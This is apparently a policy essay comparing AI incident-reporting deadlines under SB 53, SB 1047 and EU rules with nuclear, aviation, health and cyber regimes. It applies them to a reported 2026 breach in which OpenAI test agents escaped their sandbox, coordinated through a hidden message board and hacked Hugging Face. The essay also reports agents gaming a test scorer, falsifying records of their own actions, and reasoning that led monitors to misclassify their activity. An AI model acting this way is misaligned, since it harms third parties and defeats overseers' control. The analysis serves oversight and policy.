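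The dates are also a poor basis for comparing companies, because the company that searches hardest will find the most problems to disclose. The dates come mainly from internal tests and research in which no one is known to have been hurt. An incident that injured people would probably attract attention sooner, though the developer might still take weeks to learn that its model was involved.

Even so, the cases show that a leading developer won't always notice a serious intrusion within days. The lag may now be shrinking. Anthropic reports that its new monitors, which watch a model as it works and can block its actions, reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, but the company ran this test itself, on incidents it already knew about. Another set of monitors, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI case because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify the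 internet as simulated.

If live monitoring does cut detection from months to minutes, the reporting deadline will matter much more. In the Medicare case, a 15-day wait after discovery would have lengthened a 54-day delay by about a quarter. If detection took ten minutes, the same wait would account for nearly all of the delay.

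## What sets reporting deadlines in other fields

Once developers can detect incidents quickly, the right reporting deadline depends mainly on how the recipient will use the report. Some reports are *alarms*, which let the recipient act on an event still under way, and others are *records*, which let it learn from many events after they have ended. Older safety laws mostly require alarms within hours or a few days and records within weeks, though aviation is an exception.

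### Nuclear plants

The operator of an American nuclear plant must phone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within hours of certain events and often has to send a written report later. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) explains that the calls are for events where officials may have to act immediately or respond to public concern. The written reports are used in engineering studies and help staff find trends and early signs of accidents.

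The deadlines depend on how soon the NRC might need the information:

- 1 hour if the operator declares an emergency, because the NRC may have to act at once to protect the public;
- 4 hours if, for example, the reactor shuts down unexpectedly, because the NRC may want to activate part of its response plan and follow the event;
- 8 hours if, for example, a main safety barrier is seriously degraded, because the NRC may need to start a special inspection within about a day;
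- 60 days for the written report, because finding the root cause can take more than a month.

Before the 2000 rule, many of the calls now due within eight hours were due within one or four, and the written report was due within 30 days. The NRC lengthened these deadlines because it didn't need the information that soon. Most commenters, mainly utilities, wanted a single eight-hour limit for all non-emergency calls. North Carolina objected that its radiation officials advise the state's decision-makers during an incident and that later calls could delay public health decisions. The NRC kept a four-hour limit for some events. By its reasoning, a shorter deadline is justified only if someone will use the information sooner.

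The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* generally counts the deadlines for calling the NRC from when the event occurs. One commenter asked the NRC to add "or discovery", but it declined because its guidelines already covered problems discovered later. Counting from the event is workable at a plant where operators watch the instruments day and night, but it would be much harder to apply to an AI developer that learns of a break-in seven weeks later.

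After the first call, and for as long as the event lasts, the operator must immediately report any worsening, the results of its assessments, and any plant behaviour it doesn't understand. It must also keep a phone line open if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks. According to NRC guidance, the calls go to a Headquarters Operations Officer over a dedicated system. By contrast, OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went to an inbox that staff read once a day.

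### Outbreaks and cyberattacks

Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international public health emergency. An annex limits how long the assessment should take by expecting countries to be able to assess urgent events within 48 hours. SB 53 and the EU AI Act set no such limit on how long a developer may take to recognise a reportable incident.

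WHO can offer help, warn other countries, declare an emergency and recommend measures, but it can't order a country to close a market or isolate patients. Its warnings are useful only while the disease is still spreading, which explains the short deadline. The Regulations covered 196 countries when their latest amendments took effect, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025).

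The EU's NIS2 directive sets cybersecurity duties for organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* summarises the directive's deadlines for reporting a significant incident: an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident can be significant if it is capable of causing severe disruption, so the warning may arrive before any harm occurs.

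NIS2 also requires the national response team or authority to reply within 24 hours of receiving the early warning, where possible, with initial feedback and, if the organisation asks, advice on limiting the damage (copy of the directive on Springlex, 2022). The response team must provide further technical support on request. Neither Cal OES nor the AI Office has a deadline for responding to a developer.

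The Cyber Resilience Act sets a similar schedule for manufacturers of software and connected devices, who must report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) gives the same first two deadlines of 24 and 72 hours, which have applied since 11 September 2026. The response team that receives a notification normally passes it to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is sold, so that they can warn users. An AI company that sells a coding tool for customers to install may well be covered, and would then have 24 hours to report an exploited flaw even if the AI Act gave it longer or didn't apply.

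### Why aircraft operators must report immediately

In the United States, an aircraft's operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of an accident "immediately, and by the most expeditious means available". The duty also covers an overdue aircraft that the operator believes has crashed, and in that case the notice serves as an alarm. But most accidents are over before the operator reports them, and the NTSB's job is to investigate, not to run rescues. The power to ground aircraft belongs to the Federal Aviation Administration.

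Fast reporting of aircraft accidents mostly protects evidence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* requires the operator to preserve the wreckage, flight recordings and maintenance records until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. Until then, nobody may move the wreckage except to free people, prevent further damage or protect the public, and anyone who does should first photograph or sketch it if possible. The operator's written report is due within 10 days. A short deadline therefore doesn't prove that whoever receives the report intends to contain the harm.

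The immediate notice requirement also covers some near misses, such as an airliner landing on a taxiway, so the NTSB can study dangerous mistakes that killed nobody.

Article 73 of the AI Act has a partial equivalent of the wreckage rule. The provider of a high-risk system must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. The Commission's draft guidance lists modifying log files and overwriting training data as examples. SB 53's section on incidents has nothing similar. Preserving evidence needn't delay containment, because a developer can often save a copy of the model and its logs before changing anything, which is easier than preserving a crash site.

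### Drugs and medical devices

An American drug company has 15 calendar days from when it first learns of a serious and unexpected side effect to report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A side effect is unexpected if the drug's labelling doesn't already list it. The company must also investigate and, if it learns something new, send a follow-up within another 15 days. The FDA can then require a stronger warning, restrict the drug's use or begin withdrawing its approval, though it seldom has grounds to do so until similar reports accumulate.

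Manufacturers of medical devices usually have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause one. The limit falls to five working days if the problem calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The FDA collects the reports in a database and uses them to decide whether to warn doctors and the public or pursue a recall, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025).

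California's 15-day deadline matches the one in the American drug rule, but no known source connects the two. The match alone is weak evidence of a connection, since 15 days is a common legal deadline.

### The medical-device deadlines in the AI Act

The resemblance is much closer in the EU. Article 87 of the Medical Devices Regulation gives manufacturers 2, 10 or 15 days to report a problem after becoming aware of it. Article 73 of the AI Act uses the same three periods. The table compares both with the Code of Practice.

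| Deadline | Medical devices (Article 87) | High-risk AI systems (Article 73) | Systemic-risk models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious public health threat | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or widespread infringement | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | None | None | Serious cybersecurity breach |
| 10 days | Death, or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health | Death | Death |
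| 15 days | Other serious incidents | Other serious incidents | Other serious harm |

Both articles also make the report due as soon as a causal link is reasonably likely, and let the company file an incomplete report first. The drafters are unlikely to have arrived at all these similarities independently. However, the only borrowing the European Commission acknowledges in its draft guidance concerns the meaning of serious harm to health, for which it credits guidance on medical devices in a footnote.

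The AI Act changed the function of the fastest deadline in the medical device rules. Those rules set a two-day limit for reporting a public health threat, meaning an event that could create an imminent risk of death or serious illness and may need prompt action. Officials can therefore be alerted before anyone is hurt. Under the AI Act, the two-day limit covers infrastructure disruption only when it is already serious and irreversible, though officials may still be able to stop it from spreading.

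The final AI Act also dropped near misses from its definition of a serious incident. A serious incident with a medical device includes one that "might have led" to death or serious harm. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, used the same phrase and already had the 15-day limit, which the final Act kept.

For critical infrastructure, the EU often relies on older rules with shorter deadlines. Where laws such as NIS2 already require an equivalent report, the Commission's draft guidance limits Article 73 reports to breaches of fundamental rights. If an AI system disrupts a water supply, the first report may therefore be due within 24 hours under one of those laws, rather than within two days under the AI Act. This doesn't change the deadlines in the Code.

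### What a deadline of weeks takes for granted

Waiting 30 days for a report about a faulty infusion pump can be reasonable, because each incident adds a small, similar share of the total harm and most of that harm is still to come. Suppose hospitals use one model for five years, and a fault in it injures ten patients a month (these figures are invented). During a month's delay, the fault would injure about ten patients, but a recall straight afterwards could still prevent about 590 injuries.

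The regulator also has to be able to find the other pumps. *Materiovigilance in Perspective*, a review of device safety systems, says a report should include the batch, model and purchaser. These details let a manufacturer identify the hospitals that have the same product and ask them to stop using it. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* explains that reports are needed because trials before approval involve too few patients to reveal every problem.

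Some AI harms fit this pattern well. If a hosted chatbot repeatedly gives dangerous medical advice, the developer knows which version is running and can change it for every customer faster than a manufacturer could retrieve a pump. Published model weights fit badly, and so does a single intrusion that does all its damage in one night. A record of that intrusion may help prevent the next one, but a recall would have no further harm to stop.

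The FDA receives more than a million device reports a year, enough to reveal a fault that no single hospital would notice. The handful of frontier AI developers may together file only a few reports a year. That is too few for officials to find many patterns, so they would have to investigate each incident in depth, as air accident investigators do. Such investigations require far more evidence than SB 53's short statement of what happened.

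### How often companies report late

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, tested how well companies keep to the 30-day device deadline. They compared the day the manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the day the FDA received the report, for about 4.43 million first reports received between September 2019 and December 2022.

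Companies had filed 71% of the reports on time. They filed 4.5% between 31 and 180 days after learning of the event, and 9.1% later than that. The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. The BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* says that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but that figure includes about 685,000 whose timing nobody can check. About 600,000 reports, 16% of those with usable dates, were demonstrably late, and 1,004 of the late reports involved deaths.

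Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025). BD, one of the companies with the most late reports, told MedTech Dive that these reports stemmed from observations made during an inspection in March 2020. Of the usable reports, 22.4% were late for high-risk devices and 6.9% for low-risk ones, so a regulator can't assume that companies will be most punctual where the danger is greatest.

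The study measures delays from the date the manufacturer became aware of a problem, so it leaves out any time before the manufacturer noticed it. Manufacturers supplied that date themselves. The researchers couldn't tell why reports were late or whether the delays had hurt anyone, and because they studied only submitted reports, they couldn't count the ones manufacturers never sent.

The 16% figure shouldn't be applied to AI developers, who will file far fewer reports and may give each one much more attention. But the results do show that a generous deadline doesn't guarantee punctual reports. Two-thirds of the late reports were more than 180 days old, so a few extra days would hardly have helped. The researchers recommended more active enforcement, and an accompanying editorial called for regulators to look for problems in routine health records instead of waiting for manufacturers to report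 them. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be monitoring that doesn't depend on the developer's decision to report.

### Reporting in stages

A complete report takes weeks, so a faster one is usually incomplete. If a law allows only one report, legislators have to choose between speed and detail. Staged reporting avoids much of this conflict by requiring only a little information at first.

The NIS2 recitals (*NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*) limit the 24-hour warning to what the authority needs to know about the incident and what the organisation needs to seek help. Where relevant, the warning should indicate whether someone may have caused the incident deliberately and whether it could cross a border. Member states must make sure that reporting doesn't take people away from handling the incident. The organisation then provides an assessment of severity and impact within 72 hours,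 and can leave the likely cause for the final report.

The same notifications later become part of a record. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, anonymised summaries of significant incidents are produced every three months, and findings based on them every six. The nuclear rules also separate the urgent notification from the later written report. When the NRC gave operators 60 days for the written report, it expected fewer corrections afterwards, and it could wait because it had already received the information it needed in the urgent call.

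Staged reporting would also remove a common reason for delay, the wish to finish checking the facts first. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's first warning could have given just the affected portal, the date, the suspected access and a phone number, with the investigation to follow.

The Code already requires reporting in stages, but a signatory has to classify the incident before it knows whether the first report is due in two days or fifteen. NIS2's single 24-hour limit mostly avoids that problem. SB 53 doesn't stage its reporting. If California's legislators adopt the proposed 48-hour deadline and also want fuller reports, they could require a short notice within 48 hours and the details some weeks later, since requiring everything within 48 hours would probably lead companies to guess.

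The main drawback is false alarms. In the NRC's consultation, plant operators complained about having to report when a safety system had activated by mistake, for example because someone dropped an electrical lead during a test. They argued that such reports would worry the public, and one commenter warned that staff might disable safety systems during maintenance to avoid filing them. The NRC had seen no undue public alarm since the duty began in 1983, and it still needed the data to estimate how reliable the equipment was. The NRC dropped the urgent call for these events and let operators phone in the details within 60 days instead of writing a full report. AI developers have a similar incentive to avoid finding incidents, and a first report that takes ten minutes would weaken that incentive.

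## The Hugging Face breach timed against both laws

No deadline in SB 53 or the Code of Practice could have led to a report on the Hugging Face breach while it was under way, because OpenAI didn't learn that its own agents were responsible until a week after the breach ended. But OpenAI's staff had already noticed agents misbehaving three times, and if those events had been reportable, officials could have heard about them before the breach.

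### Three warnings before the attack

Most of the dates come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI tests its models by running them as agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. During training runs in May, agents began leaving each other messages in an internal service that supplied them with software. By 26 May, some were also using the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both activities around that time.

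On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. The service crashed late on 4 July, and the next day responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents regained internet access a day later.

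OpenAI says its incident response leaders hadn't yet understood that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. The company accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### From the attack to its publication

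At 4:38 a.m. UTC on Saturday 11 July, agents extracted the first confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems. That afternoon they began running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they had gone from a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. The intrusion continued until 13 July.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives a total of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including the escape from OpenAI's sandbox, with 7,677 on 11 July. These actions were spread over more than four days, although KQED described them as taking place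 within hours.

According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself "earlier this week" with a monitoring system that uses AI to sort security alerts. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and told law enforcement, but when it published the disclosure it still didn't know whose model had attacked it.

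On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later another alert led OpenAI's responders to a new intrusion, this time into OpenAI's systems. They began stopping the ExploitGym runs within six hours. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation. OpenAI published the connection on 21 July.

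### What the outside investigators agreed not to examine

Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, using AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. The investigators also agreed to leave out OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes.

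OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also say that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their findings.

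These limits matter because the legal deadlines depend on what the developer knew and when. The warning of 26 May fell outside the agreed period, and the investigators didn't assess how well staff handled the two later warnings. The dates of all three therefore rest on OpenAI's account. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, which is not an independent inquiry into its decisions.

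### Why the breach probably wasn't reportable in California

When legislators asked about incident reports on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES replied that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, according to the CalMatters transcript. He answered in passing and didn't go through the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. He could have meant that OpenAI was too small a developer for the law to cover, but Mission Local understood him to mean that the hack didn't meet the threshold. That reading is more likely, because his office later told Mission Local that SB 53 doesn't cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

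OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but SB 53's definition counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and no one is known to have been hurt. The same condition applies to the theft of model weights, and OpenAI's account of the breach doesn't describe any such theft.

The provision on catastrophic risk comes closer to covering the breach. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the known harm to Hugging Face was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It would be hard to argue that the risk had materialized even in part, because Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or the software it distributes.

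Deception is the remaining category, and the only one that doesn't require harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026) concluded that the breach might meet some parts of the deception test but probably not all. At the time, nobody outside the companies knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything.

The August reports supplied much of the missing detail. OpenAI and Fortune (2026) describe agents searching Hugging Face for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Some agents researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs available to its scorers and monitors,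 and that there was little sign of agents trying to fool human reviewers.

Whether this was deception "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of the developer depends partly on whether a test scorer counts as a control. It arguably does if its purpose is to catch cheating. The agents believed the scorer would check their records to see how they had obtained the answer, and they tried to get around that check. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI hadn't implemented one.

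The deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to satisfy, because the breach caused limited financial loss and no injuries. OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, which supports the opposite view. But SB 53 requires the deception itself, not the breach, to demonstrate the risk, and faking a record to pass a test is much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe than breaking into another company. Snow's answer was therefore probably right, although the falsified records make the case closer than it looked when he gave it.

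OpenAI's witness at the same hearing said he couldn't yet give a categorical legal classification of the incident either. If the 15 days had started on 20 July, they would have ended on 4 August, six days before he spoke.

The same question could come up in New York and Illinois, whose laws define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena. SB 53's enacted definition is also narrower than its author's press release suggested. The release, on the California State Senate site, gives "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what developers would have to report.

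### Does SB 53 exclude evaluations?

SB 53's exclusion for safety evaluations covers only tests designed to bring out deception, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking ability. The law's text therefore doesn't support KQED's report that SB 53 "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". Arnold and Llerena also think OpenAI probably could not have relied on the exclusion.

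If an agent in a future, ordinary hacking test escaped its developer's control and injured somebody, the developer would have to report it, even if the test was deliberate and the model unreleased. The existing law already covers models in training or evaluation because its duties begin with training, although The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* presents OpenAI's proposed amendment as a way to bring them within the law. The Hugging Face breach was not reportable because it did not cause the harm that most of the law's definition of a reportable incident requires.

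### Applying the EU rules

Two models took part, and Article 55 of the AI Act may apply to them differently. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking. OpenAI could argue that Article 55 didn't apply to that model because it hadn't reached the market.

That argument is harder to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers. The test used the same model, with fewer safeguards than the commercial version. One GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face production server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

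Even for GPT-5.6, Article 55 would require a report only if the breach led to one of the harms on the Act's list. Hugging Face's repair costs might count as serious harm to property. If the private data included personal information, the breach may also have infringed EU data protection law. Both are inferences, and the published accounts aren't detailed enough to settle either.

The Code of Practice is a firmer basis for a duty to report, because OpenAI signed it in 2025 and it also covers unreleased models. An attack on another company's production systems fits its category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which has the five-day deadline. This too is an inference from the wording, and it assumes the category isn't limited to breaches that cause one of the Act's listed harms.

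The five days would probably have started on 20 July. OpenAI had known about the breach since at least 17 July, but the Code counts from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the alert of 19 July didn't yet point to Hugging Face. An initial report would then have been due by 25 July.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI sent the AI Office a report. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED doesn't name the AI Office among them. The AI Office could have received a confidential report without announcing it. If OpenAI sent nothing, the Commission couldn't yet have penalised it in July.

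### Would SB 1047 have covered the breach?

Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because there were several ways to trigger the bill.

The bill's text mostly supports him. It defined an AI safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on critical infrastructure. The possible causes included a model autonomously doing something its user hadn't requested and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The Hugging Face breach fits both descriptions. Unlike SB 53, the bill didn't require deception when no one had been hurt.

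OpenAI could still have argued that a break-in at a software platform didn't demonstrably make mass casualties more likely. Someone could reply that agents capable of this could attack a hospital or a power company the same way, and that OpenAI had failed to contain them. That reply seems stronger, so the bill would probably have required a report, though this is less certain than Wiener implied.

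Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that SB 1047 could also have led to mandatory audits and further measures against loss of control. He may be right, but the bill's kill switch would have made little difference, because OpenAI could have stopped the run on 27 June and its on-call staff decided it didn't need to.

### When the reports would have been due

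The table applies three deadlines to each date when OpenAI learned something important. It treats every event as reportable, which is doubtful for most and wrong for some.

| What OpenAI learned | SB 1047 (72 hours) | Code of Practice (5 days) | SB 53 (15 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: agents in a test had triggered a security alert | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
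| 5 July: agents had taken over an internal service | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: agents had probably breached Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

Every deadline in the last row falls at least ten days after the attack ended, and even a 24-hour limit would have expired eight days after it, on 21 July.

The takeover discovered on 5 July is the most plausible basis for an earlier report. SB 53 wouldn't have required one, because nobody was hurt and the known facts don't clearly amount to deception. An administrator-level takeover by agents that were supposed to be isolated is serious in any ordinary sense, and OpenAI knew the same day that the agents were responsible. Under the Code, OpenAI could still argue that an intrusion confined to its own test infrastructure wasn't a serious cybersecurity breach.

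On that view, a report was due by Friday 10 July, hours before the agents took their first data from Hugging Face. SB 1047's 72 hours would have given officials about two days longer. Either report would probably have described a problem that OpenAI believed it had fixed. It couldn't have named Hugging Face as the next victim or explained the message board, whose importance OpenAI's security leaders had missed. An official might have asked whether it was safe to resume testing so soon, but the AI Office had no power to insist on an answer.

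A better alarm inside OpenAI would have helped more than any of these reports. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own estimate in hindsight, and on-call staff had let the run continue after an alert in June. But acting on an alert from the current system could have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

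### Stopping this attack and preventing others

Hugging Face contained the attack without help from OpenAI or any official, though it may also have been lucky. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons they couldn't determine, and that the attack wound down afterwards. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that its weekend response had been too slow.

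When OpenAI made the connection, a report could still help people repair the damage or protect themselves. The agents had also used a customer's account on an unnamed storage platform and broken into another customer's application on the cloud service Modal. They had exploited previously unknown flaws in JFrog's software, which might have left its other customers exposed too. OpenAI worked with JFrog on fixes, but SB 53 wouldn't have required OpenAI to warn any of these companies.

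OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin the search that uncovered its own three break-ins. A confidential report to Cal OES or the AI Office wouldn't have done so unless officials passed the warning on. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to share such information with the public and with vulnerable companies.

OpenAI itself needed to learn from the attack on Hugging Face sooner. The intrusion it detected on 19 July, six days after that attack, involved agents running on a different model. They found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI shut down most of the research models involved by 23 July, but found another version still running on 29 July.

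A report's contents may matter more for preventing a repeat than whether it arrives a few days sooner or later. Arnold and Llerena would give companies more time to report many events, including ones like this breach, so that they can concentrate on limiting the damage. They want the reports to explain how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long detection took, and whether anything similar had happened before. The short statement of facts required by SB 53 needn't answer any of these questions. OpenAI voluntarily answered the last question 37 days after it discovered its role. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than anything California would receive under SB 53. A week earlier, according to The Next Web, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for rules forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by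 their agents.

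## Whether the deadlines assume that harm can be contained

By the time OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the attack had been over for a week, so no deadline for reporting it could have helped to contain it. A critic might generalise from this case and argue that a deadline of several days makes sense only if someone can still contain the harm several days later:

1. A report helps to correct an incident only if someone can act on it before the harm is complete.
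2. SB 53 and the EU AI Act aim at harms that may be fast, vast or irreversible.
3. Most events become reportable only after they have caused harm, and most deadlines then allow days.
4. So, for those harms, the report arrives too late to correct anything.

### What the text of the laws supports

Premise 3 comes almost directly from the laws. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses, whereas SB 53's deception provision can cover an event that has hurt nobody. The other main exception to this focus on past harm is the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches.

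The text of SB 53 supports part of premise 2. Its findings, as AGORA reproduces them, list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible sources of catastrophe, and the law counts a risk as catastrophic only above 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The law is plainly meant to address vast harms, and deaths are irreversible. But neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act specifies how quickly these harms would unfold.

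Premise 1 is true if "correct" means containing the incident, and it then amounts to the timing condition. But correction also includes repair, penalties and new rules, and a report can help with all of these after the harm is complete.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because harm can meet premise 2 ("fast, vast *or* irreversible") without being fast. A contagious disease can kill thousands of people over several months, and a report in the second week could still prevent most of those deaths. The critic therefore needs a further premise, that the harm is usually complete before anyone has detected it, reported it and responded. That depends on how incidents develop, so the wording of a law can't establish it. It was true of the Slammer worm, which infected most vulnerable machines within ten minutes, but it wouldn't be true of an outbreak in which cases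 double every five days.

Developers may also report well before the deadline. The argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that both laws allow a developer to report some of the harms they target when it is too late to contain them.

### Reports as evidence for later rules

Defenders of the deadlines can reject premise 1 by arguing that incident reports are mainly records meant to help policymakers learn. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes this case in the most detail. They wrote it for the working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, and the legislature credits that group in SB 53's findings with recommending "sound principles".

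Their case is based on regulators' limited knowledge of how a new technology can fail. If regulators define reportable events by their bad outcomes, they don't have to list every possible failure in advance and can learn the causes from the reports. Pooled reports can also reveal a weakness that several systems share, so companies can fix it before it causes a worse accident. The arrangement is fairly cheap because companies bear reporting costs only when something has happened, and regulators don't have to watch them continuously.

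Bommasani and colleagues also describe problems with incident reporting. Agencies need staff to investigate reports, and the federal government's mandatory cyber-incident reporting is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years, though Bommasani and colleagues think the benefits probably far exceed the cost. Companies and practitioners sometimes fail to report even when the law requires it. Systems in other fields have used criteria so broad that they risked "drowning signal in noise". The working group therefore advised starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms and revising it as reports come in. SB 53's narrow definition fits this advice.

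Ziosi and colleagues apply similar reasoning to SB 53 itself. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench bad policies by acting too early or leave people exposed to serious risks by waiting. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence while companies manage the risks and public bodies check their claims. The two documents aren't independent endorsements, because Scott Singer was a lead writer of both and Tino Cuéllar contributed to both. But people with different perspectives have reached a similar view. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms", and Brookings describes disclosure as the information infrastructure that future AI policy will need.

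Learning is clearly one purpose of the reports, but according to SB 53's findings, timely reports are also essential so that authorities are "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The word "ongoing" would be out of place if the reports were only for study. Learning can't explain the 24-hour rule either, because improving future legislation doesn't require an urgent alert to the police.

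If the only purpose of incident reports were learning, the exact deadline would hardly matter. An incident that Cal OES reviews in mid-January 2027, just after its first yearly summary is due, might not appear in a summary until January 2028. Cal OES may forward the individual report sooner, but for legislators who rely on the summaries, it would make almost no difference whether Cal OES received the report after two days or 15. The report's contents would matter far more, and SB 53 requires only a short statement that needn't explain the cause.

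Learning can also begin before harm occurs. Bommasani and colleagues want policy to draw on predictions, simulations and adversarial tests as well as observed harms, and they note that reporting systems in other fields collect reports of near misses. The evidence-gathering case is therefore a reply to premise 1, but it makes SB 53's narrow triggers harder to defend in the long run.

Whether a faster deadline has any effect will depend partly on how California triages the reports, which Ziosi and colleagues list among the state's early design choices. A report that arrives within 24 hours but waits two weeks in a queue is no more useful for containing harm than one that arrives on day 15 and is read immediately.

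### Leaving containment to the developer

A defender of SB 53 might instead accept premise 1 and reply that containing an incident is the developer's job, so the report only has to inform the state. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it responds to critical safety incidents and covers the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. On this view, the developer should have contained the incident on day one, even if it doesn't report it until day 15.

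This is a sensible division of labour when the model is running on the developer's own computers. But SB 53 doesn't require smaller frontier developers to have a framework, even though they must also report incidents. Large developers must have one, but according to the California State Assembly analysis, the law prescribes no particular standards and only requires them to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, so a company could follow a weak framework perfectly and still contain an incident badly.

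Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company follows its framework. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about compliance, but somebody first has to discover that a statement is false. California's two auditing laws of September 2026 don't close this gap because they don't make an audit a condition of doing business in the state, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains.

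Some harms are also beyond the developer's control. In its announcement of the July breach, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, OpenAI credits the victim, Hugging Face, with having "detected and contained" the agent, work that would fall to the developer under this defence.

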